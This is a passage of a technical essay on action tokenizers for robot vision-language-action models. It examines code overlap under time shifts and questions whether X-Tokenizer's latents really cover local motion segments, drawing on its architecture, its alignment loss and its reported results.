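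If the chunk moves forward by two steps instead, the codes become 6, 4, 2 and 0. Three of the four original codes remain, each one place earlier, but no new code matches the old code at its position. The overlap rate would be 0% even though the local encoder reused its codes as intended. A better test for local codes would shift the chunk by one nominal window and compare each new code with the old code one place later.

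Local codes are more stable when the movement changes at only one moment. Suppose a gripper signal is divided into eight blocks of four steps and the gripper closes at step 10. Shifting the signal one step earlier makes the gripper close at step 9, which changes only the third block, so the other seven codes stay the same. With QueST's encoder, the same shift could change codes 3 to 8, because they all depend on step 9. With OAT or ActionCodec, it could change every code, though training for overlap makes many changes too small to cross a boundary between codes.

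Binning, whose tokens each depend on a single step, had an overlap rate of 39%, close to the rates for VQ-VLA and MiniVLA, whose codes each depend on a whole chunk. Binning used 1,000 bins per dimension, so even small changes in speed can change a token, and wider bins would give a higher overlap rate. Dong and colleagues' comparison includes no learned tokenizer with short windows, so it doesn't show how much overlap one could reach.

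### X-Tokenizer and the claim that each latent covers a segment

A tokenizer's description can suggest that its codes are local even if its network doesn't enforce locality. Kang and colleagues write that each latent in X-Tokenizer "summarizes a coherent motion sub-segment". The encoder turns 64 actions into 16 latents, so each latent nominally covers four steps. Four residual codebooks then quantize each latent into four codes.

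The network first mixes information across the whole chunk with twelve self-attention layers, which mask only padding. Sixteen learned queries then attend to the entire result, so any action can affect any latent. The decoder also attends to all the latents and applies four more self-attention layers, so each code can affect all 64 actions.

The queries could still learn to focus on separate stretches of time, and one of X-Tokenizer's training losses may encourage this. The loss pairs each latent with features that another model extracts from the camera images and instruction at the corresponding moment. It trains the latent to be more similar to those features than to features from other moments and other chunks.

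Kang and colleagues measured the similarity between all 16 latents and all 16 moments. It was highest between each latent and its corresponding moment, reaching about 0.60 in the middle of the chunk and weakening towards the ends. This is the closest they come to evidence for the claim. It shows that the latents are aligned with time, but not that each one depends only on the actions at its moment. An encoder that used the whole chunk and each latent's place in the sequence could produce the same pattern, and the wider context might even help it identify the right image.

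The noise test doesn't settle the question either, because Kang and colleagues added noise to all the actions at once. Measuring the windows would require changing one action at a time.

X-Tokenizer complicates this test because it records the hand's position at each step relative to its position just before the chunk. If the hand moves 1 cm at every step, the recorded values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If the first movement is 2 cm instead, they become 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. Even a latent that depended only on its own four recorded values would therefore change whenever an earlier movement changed. The test needs two runs, one that changes a single recorded position and one that changes a single movement.

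X-Tokenizer's performance on robots isn't evidence of locality. In seven real-world tasks, adding three training losses raised the average progress score from 69.1% to 77.4%. Only one of those losses pairs latents with moments, so its own contribution is unknown. The codes were used only to train the vision-language model. During the trials, a separate network produced continuous actions, so there were no predicted codes to inspect if, for example, the gripper closed early.
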